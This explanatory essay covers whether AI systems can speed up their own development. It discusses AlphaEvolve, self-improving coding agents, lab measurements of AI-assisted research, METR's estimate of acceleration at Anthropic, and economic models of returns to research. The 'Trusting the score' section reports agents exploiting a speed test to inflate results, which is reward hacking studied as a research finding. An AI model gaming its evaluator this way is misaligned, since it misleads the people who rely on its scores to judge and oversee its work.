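Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AlphaEvolve system sped up a kernel, a small and heavily used routine, by 23%. The kernel multiplies large matrices in the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on. The speedup shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Amdahl's law implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

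AlphaEvolve also removed unneeded bits from the Verilog of an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. After the edit passed checks that the circuit still worked correctly, Google included it in the design of an upcoming chip. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a repost of a company update, reports that by May 2026 Google was regularly using the system to design its next generation of AI chips.

These improvements do form a loop, since AlphaEvolve helps train the models that power it. But on a 100-day training run, a 1% saving brings the next Gemini model forward by one day, which is unlikely to help AlphaEvolve much with its next discovery. Google could instead use the saving to train a slightly better model, but the effect would still be small. Google reported these figures itself.

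In each round of the cycle that Google Cloud says "repeats recursively", AlphaEvolve changes the program it is working on rather than itself. It has improved a separate search program by redesigning parts of it. That program, which searches for ways to multiply matrices, found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method.

### Why improvement levels off

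None of these loops changed a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

| System | What the loop changed | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver, a small scaffold | Model and scoring tasks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's scaffold | Model, benchmark, rules for choosing parents |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The coding agent's scaffold | Model, benchmark, rules for choosing edits |
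| ELITE | The coding agent's scaffold | Model and automatic checks |
| AIDE² | The research agent's scaffold, including its search method | Models, tasks, outer agent |
| AlphaEvolve | Products such as a kernel and a circuit | Evolutionary procedure and evaluator |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits what the DGM can achieve. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) makes a more general argument. Suppose the changes an agent can reach with its current model and tools allow a score of at most 60%. If it starts at 20%, its future gains can't total more than 40 points, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. The agent can keep improving at the same pace only if the set of reachable changes keeps growing.

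Rewriting the scaffold might enlarge that set. For instance, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it to check fixes it previously couldn't. The unchanged model would still set an upper limit, but nobody knows how high it is or how quickly an agent might approach it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore want safety audits to track changes to the scaffold as well as retraining. They point out that companies' current rules mostly call for new assessments after changes in training.

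There is evidence that agents level off, but the reason is less clear. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had two Claude models try to fix 55 real bugs and revise their work over several rounds. For the stronger model, the average gain from successive revisions fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the tasks still unsolved in later rounds were fewer and harder, which could explain part of the fall. The team also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company and found that the amount of code changed usually shrank from one commit to the next. They found the same pattern in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools existed. The researchers concede that it may only reflect how people normally edit, with large changes first and polishing later.

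Improvements also sometimes undo each other. In *SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a fixed model revised plain-language descriptions of a program's parts until an agent could rebuild working code from them. Correcting the description of one part could break another. Like the DGM, the system keeps several partial solutions instead of only the latest.

A higher score doesn't show whether an agent can solve new problems or only solves the same ones faster. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) illustrates the difference with a toy repair program. The program being repaired combines eight inputs through seven gates, each AND, OR or XOR, so there are 3^7 = 2,187 possible versions. Trying them in order takes 1,094 checks on average. A search that learns from counterexamples, as Sketch does, needs about ten, but it can't repair anything that the slower search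 couldn't.

Locking a gate limits which tasks a program can solve. For example, a program might have four inputs, with one gate combining the first pair, another combining the second pair, and a locked AND gate combining their outputs. The program should output 1 if both inputs in either pair are 1. For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, the correct answer is 1. But AND, OR and XOR all turn the second pair into 0, so the locked gate outputs 0 whatever the other two gates are. Even a better search can't solve this task until somebody unlocks the top gate.

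Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose but have not run an experiment that would separate these effects in real agents. It would keep the model fixed and compare scaffolds with no tools, with tests, with code search, and with the ability to write and keep new tools. If the better scaffolds solved no new tasks even after many attempts, they would only have made the search faster.

### Trusting the score

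A loop that keeps the highest-scoring changes will also keep a change that exploits a flaw in the scoring. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this by asking their agents to speed up small routines, then testing whether the gains remained when the routines ran inside real training programs. The starting agent exploited the speed test in 21 of 38 cases, the final agent in 12, and Weco's human-engineered agent in 15. The drop between the starting and final agents is encouraging because nothing in the loop directly rewarded avoiding such exploits. The researchers can't say which rewrites caused it, but keeping the selection data hidden from the research agent may have helped.

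The scorer can also be wrong without anyone trying to fool it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues wrote their own scoring program and first tried it on 50 fixes they knew to be correct, and it rejected 23 of them. A self-improving agent working with that scorer would have been pushed to satisfy its errors. Repeating a check reduces random mistakes, but Lu points out that repeated agreement doesn't show that a model acting as judge is right. A better benchmark score also doesn't guarantee better performance in use.

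Testing agents reliably takes many runs. Trying 80 agents on 60 tasks each takes 4,800 runs, and halving the random error in their scores takes about four times as many. ELITE avoids most of this testing during the search, but someone still has to run the tests afterwards to see whether the agent improved.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future system could rewrite its own training program and so change the model's weights. That could raise the limit that a fixed model places on improvement, but testing a single change might then require a whole training run.

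## Whether AI can speed up its own development

Improving a language model itself, not just its scaffold, means repeating much of the process of building a new one. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. How much sooner the next model arrives depends on how much of that process is writing code and whether AI can also speed up the rest.

### What it takes to build a new model

Suppose a researcher thinks a model would learn more if it saw easy documents before hard ones. She writes code that sorts the training data, trains a few small models with the sorting and a few without, and compares their scores. If sorting helps, she tries again with larger models, because a change that improves a small model can fail to improve a big one. Her managers then decide whether to use it in the main training run, which may occupy thousands of chips for months. Afterwards, other staff test the finished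 model and decide whether it is fit to release.

An agent could do nearly all the typing in this example, but typing is only part of each step.

| Part of the work | What software can do | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Write it, debug it, make it faster | Chips to test it at full scale |
| Data | Collect, filter and generate it | Facts and problems that nobody has written down yet |
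| Experiments | Set them up, watch them, analyse the results | Chips, running time, a choice of which to run |
| Main training run | Repair failures, reduce the calculation needed | Many chips for weeks or months |
| Evaluation | Write and run tests | Judgement about what to test and which results to trust |

Most of the computing power used to develop AI goes to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. The other 90% went to training that did not directly affect a released model.

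### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

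The 52-fold speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left, as Anthropic warns. Real training runs won't get 52 times faster, because specialists have already optimised the code that trains large models. AlphaEvolve's improvement to a Gemini kernel, for example, shortened training by 1%. The comparison between models is more useful, since they all started from the same code. It shows a very large gain within a year on work with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

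Anthropic also gave Claude agents a more open research problem, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, a step at which many human ideas also stall.

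To test judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed other Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged their answers against what the researcher had done. It preferred the answer from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%. But the comparison favoured the models, because Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when people did badly. On 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence of progress, but the models are not yet good enough for researchers to usually take their advice.

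In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

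Anthropic's index is indirect evidence that AI can help speed up the development of future models, although Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls it the clearest indication yet. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. AI's share of the work can also rise because agents take on extra tasks. If a team does 100 tasks in the usual way and then has agents lead 35 more that nobody would otherwise have done, AI leads 26% of the total, but the original 100 take as long as before.

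OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

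The agents also need supervision. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Share of output is a poor measure of who does the planning, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

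Human attention is already in short supply. An internal Anthropic study, described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. An agent that did its own part instantly would therefore shorten the average session by only about a fifth. The delay may matter less than this suggests, because some people work with other agents while one waits. Setting up and supervising agents grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. According to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the same study, people on some teams would need more than half their working week to read everything their Claude sessions produce.

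Researchers outside the companies have tested whether agents can do a whole research project. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they fit the companies' accounts, in which agents are much better at carrying out research than at deciding what would make it convincing.

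### Whether progress has become faster

If AI is speeding up research as a whole, better models should be arriving sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. That month Ramez Naam, who had earlier used Intel as an example of feedback that meets resistance, argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that the data for 2026 did not show an intelligence explosion. He said AI systems' results on real research tasks from OpenAI had stayed flat. OpenAI says its agents' success on tasks from its researchers generally rose between January and July, though these may not be the tasks Naam meant.

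The industry-wide figures support Naam. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best model's score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch had already measured growth of about 15 points a year after April 2024.

METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic in November. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR spent eleven weeks with access to the company's training information, staff and unreleased results. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to using AI in research and development,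 but considered that figure very uncertain too.

Differences in timing and coverage may explain why these findings seem to conflict. A twofold speedup that began in late 2025 might not yet have looked sustained in September. Epoch's index follows whichever company has the best model, while METR followed one company. A company that is catching up can improve faster than the frontier. METR's study also included unreleased Anthropic models that Epoch could not have tested.

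METR's estimate is still the best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but readers have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic's cuts included most of the evidence that best supported METR's conclusions. The index METR used covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

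In informal polls on Slack, some Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. An overall speedup of about twofold suggests either that they overestimated or that most of their gain went into work that wasn't delaying the next model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic report, also urges caution about such surveys. It criticises the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR found something close to this in November, when Anthropic's researchers still used Claude mainly as an assistant.

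Sustained self-improvement would require the pace of progress to keep rising. If Anthropic continues to make two years' progress every year, AI has given it a single large boost.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research, and its supply of chips is fixed. *Software efficiency* is how much the company can do with those chips, so a method that trains an equally good model with half the computation doubles it. If doubling efficiency also lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. Progress then depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

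Economists describe this with the *returns to software research*, *r*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency is then proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power *r*.

If *r* is 1, cumulative effort has to double for efficiency to double, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much new work as the one before. But the AI researchers now do twice as much work per month, so it takes the same time. If *r* is 0.7, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.7), or 2.69. Each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work as the last, with researchers who are only twice as productive, so it takes 2.69/2 = 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes

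2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 19.7 months | About 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.8 months | About 3 years |

With *r* at 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 55 months. Efficiency can't keep doubling forever, because a useful program has to do some calculation, so *r* must eventually fall. But even a short period with *r* above 1 could bring a great deal of progress, since ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

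The model also assumes that every improvement helps research immediately. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay before an improvement makes research more productive. For example, a better training method helps the AI researchers only after the company has trained a new model with it. That delay sets a minimum length for each round, however large *r* is, much as fixed physical steps would in Yudkowsky's model.

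### Estimates of *r*

Researchers usually estimate *r* by comparing how fast efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. They measure efficiency growth from records of how much computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Effort is harder to measure because it includes people, experiments and, more recently, AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues combine the growth rates of these inputs, weighting each by how much companies spend on it. They estimate that effort triples each year, because staff at leading companies have grown two- or threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They use an estimate that efficiency also triples each year, which makes *r* equal to 1.

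Estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. The table shows *r* for each of the other estimates Cunningham and colleagues list, again assuming that effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What it covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Basic training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Basic training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Basic training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All of training | 1.1 |
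| 10 times | All of training | 2.1 |

Estimates of *r* for other kinds of software vary by a similar amount. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, who set out the methods in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, while Epoch estimated about 1.4 for image recognition. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated a chance of about 60% that AI would fit more than three years of progress into one once it fully automated this research. Their range includes both fast acceleration and a slowdown, so the data don't show whether *r* is above or below 1.

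Research is not yet fully automated, so Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much more research a company gets done when its models improve by one ECI point, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In past data, doubling the efficiency of training raised a model's score by about 4.5 points. With *r* at 1, research effort therefore has to double by the time models gain 4.5 points, or progress will slow. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this takes about 15% more effort per point.

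They estimate the actual figure has been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI gave programmers no clear speedup. Anthropic's staff later said AI made them about four times as productive, and 9% growth per point compounds to about a factor of four over 16 points. At that rate, doubling efficiency increases research effort by only about 47%. With no new people or chips, each doubling would take about 1.35 times as long as the last, as in the row for *r* = 0.7.

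The comparison of 9% with 15% is less precise than it looks. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain is twofold, research effort grew by only about 4% per point. They also think the percentage is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calculation came out two months before METR's report on Anthropic and averages over a period in which AI's help grew a lot, so it is a reasonable estimate for the past two years but a weak basis for predicting the next two.

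### Whether experiments will run short of chips

Past estimates of *r* come from years when companies added both researchers and chips. If AI suddenly supplied a huge number of researchers, they would have to share the existing chips for their experiments.

Suppose a company suddenly has 100 times as many researchers (*L* = 100) but the same supply of chips (*E* = 1). Each formula below gives an output of 1 at the start, when *L* and *E* are both 1.

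| How researchers and chips combine | Formula | Output with 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Either can replace the other | (*L* + *E*) / 2 | 50.5 |
| Each can partly replace the other | √(*L* × *E*) | 10 |
| Each is of little use without the other | 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*E*) | 1.98 |

In the middle row, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 41%, so progress speeds up only if *r* is above 2. In the last row, output stays below 2 no matter how many researchers are added, so any acceleration soon ends.

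Sceptics can make a good argument from how companies spend. A company that spends well puts more money into the inputs that add more to its results, so each input's share of spending should roughly show how much it matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If that share held as AI researchers multiplied, a hundred times as many would raise output only about 4.6-fold, and *r* would have to exceed 3.

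Many algorithmic improvements also seem to need large amounts of computing power. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that efficiency had grown faster for the largest models than for small ones. If the best new ideas help only in ever larger training runs, a company with a fixed supply of chips will soon stop benefiting from them. But companies may have found this kind of improvement because they were looking for it. They were getting more chips every year, so they had little reason to search for ideas that help when the supply is fixed.

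Optimists answer that researchers can get more out of each experiment. Agents can find bugs before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early and choose tests that are more likely to settle a question. More efficient software also reduces the calculation many experiments need. If training a test model takes half as much, the same chips can train twice as many. In the table's terms, *E* then rises as well as *L*, and an *r* above 1 could be enough again. This doesn't help with ideas that researchers have to test at full size, and nobody knows how many of the important ones are like that.

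Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer the question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four AI companies. Researchers and chips seemed able to replace each other when the paper measured experiments by total computing power, but both seemed necessary when it allowed for the growing size of the best models. Both versions use the same few companies and years, so there is little basis for choosing between them.

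OpenAI says that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but its supply of chips had also grown. It expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. A company could learn much more by randomly giving some teams extra researchers and others extra chips, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. That would be expensive, so as a substitute they propose asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

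### Better chips and more chips

The supply of chips isn't fixed for ever, and AI could help increase it. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops:

1. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI on the same chips.
2. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more AI.
3. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips.

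The software loop is the quickest, since a new chip design takes months to develop and manufacture, and a new factory takes years. Forethought thinks each loop could drive accelerating progress alone. So if a shortage of chips for experiments stalls the software loop, progress might speed up again later, at a pace that depends on factories. Verkor's agent and Google's use of AlphaEvolve are early signs of the chip technology loop, but neither addresses the slow physical work of developing a manufacturing process.

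A simpler way to get more chips is to buy them. Better models bring an AI company more money, which it spends on chips to train still better models. Cunningham and colleagues say this already happens at individual companies, though outside investors still fund most of the spending. In their model, the strengths of the loops add up, and growth accelerates if the total exceeds 1. With their figures of 9% and 15%, the software loop's strength is a little under 0.6. For growth to accelerate, the loops through revenue, chips and data would have to add more than 0.4.

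AI could possibly speed up its own development through feedback loops that involve data centre construction and the wider economy, but these loops would probably be slow. They also depend on people outside the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. For the whole world economy to contribute, AI would also have to raise output across many industries, and most executives in a recent survey said it had so far not affected their firm's productivity.

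### Problems that come from use

Some researchers think that AI progress depends more on new problems than on new algorithms, and that many of those problems only come up when people use the models. Developers might never think to test a case where a customer sends a spreadsheet with two different meanings of "total" and then changes her mind halfway through. Once enough users complain, the company can turn such cases into training tasks. If this is how models mostly improve, a million AI researchers working in a data centre without contact with users would soon run out of useful things to learn.

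Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of the text that models learn from. Filtering may bring only a one-time gain. AI could write a growing share of the training tasks itself, which would weaken this objection to the idea that AI can speed up its own development. But it would still need a way to tell which tasks resemble real work.

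AI may therefore get much better at some tasks and not at others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI quickly improves at work that can be scored automatically, such as making training code faster, but not at work that is harder to judge. Suppose two parts of the training process each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and improving it further can never make the whole process more than twice as efficient. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other part too. Anthropic's rise from 3 to 52 times is on the kind of task where such a burst of progress would appear first.

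Anthropic argues that famous breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude already does well. That is a reason to expect a large speedup, but a company still has to wait for people to use a model before it can see what breaks in real use.

### Forecasts of an automated coder

An automated coder would be an AI system that could do all of an AI company's programming. One way to guess when it might arrive is to extend the trend in METR's time horizon. Anthropic does this and concludes that, if the trend holds, in 2027 AI could do tasks that take a skilled person weeks.

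The horizon would need about seven doublings to grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to 2,000 hours, or one working year. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, it would get there in July 2028. If it goes back to doubling every seven months, it would get there in April 2030. These are rough estimates, and both dates could be too late because the 16-hour starting point is a lower bound. A system with a 2,000-hour horizon would still fail half of the year-long tasks.

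Other forecasts concern systems that do more than code. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028, though this is a company target, not a neutral prediction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such a system would need both programming ability and the judgement that agents still lack.

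Automating coding wouldn't necessarily make progress much faster, because of Amdahl's law. In August 2025, METR asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely it was that growth in *effective compute*, which combines chips with software efficiency, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median forecaster said 8%. They answered before METR measured the speedup at Anthropic, so they might give higher numbers now.

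These forecasts also assume that companies keep training. When OpenAI tightened restrictions on Astra in August 2026, the number of chips used for models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. A pause on only the most capable models can therefore delay them while slowing other research much less.
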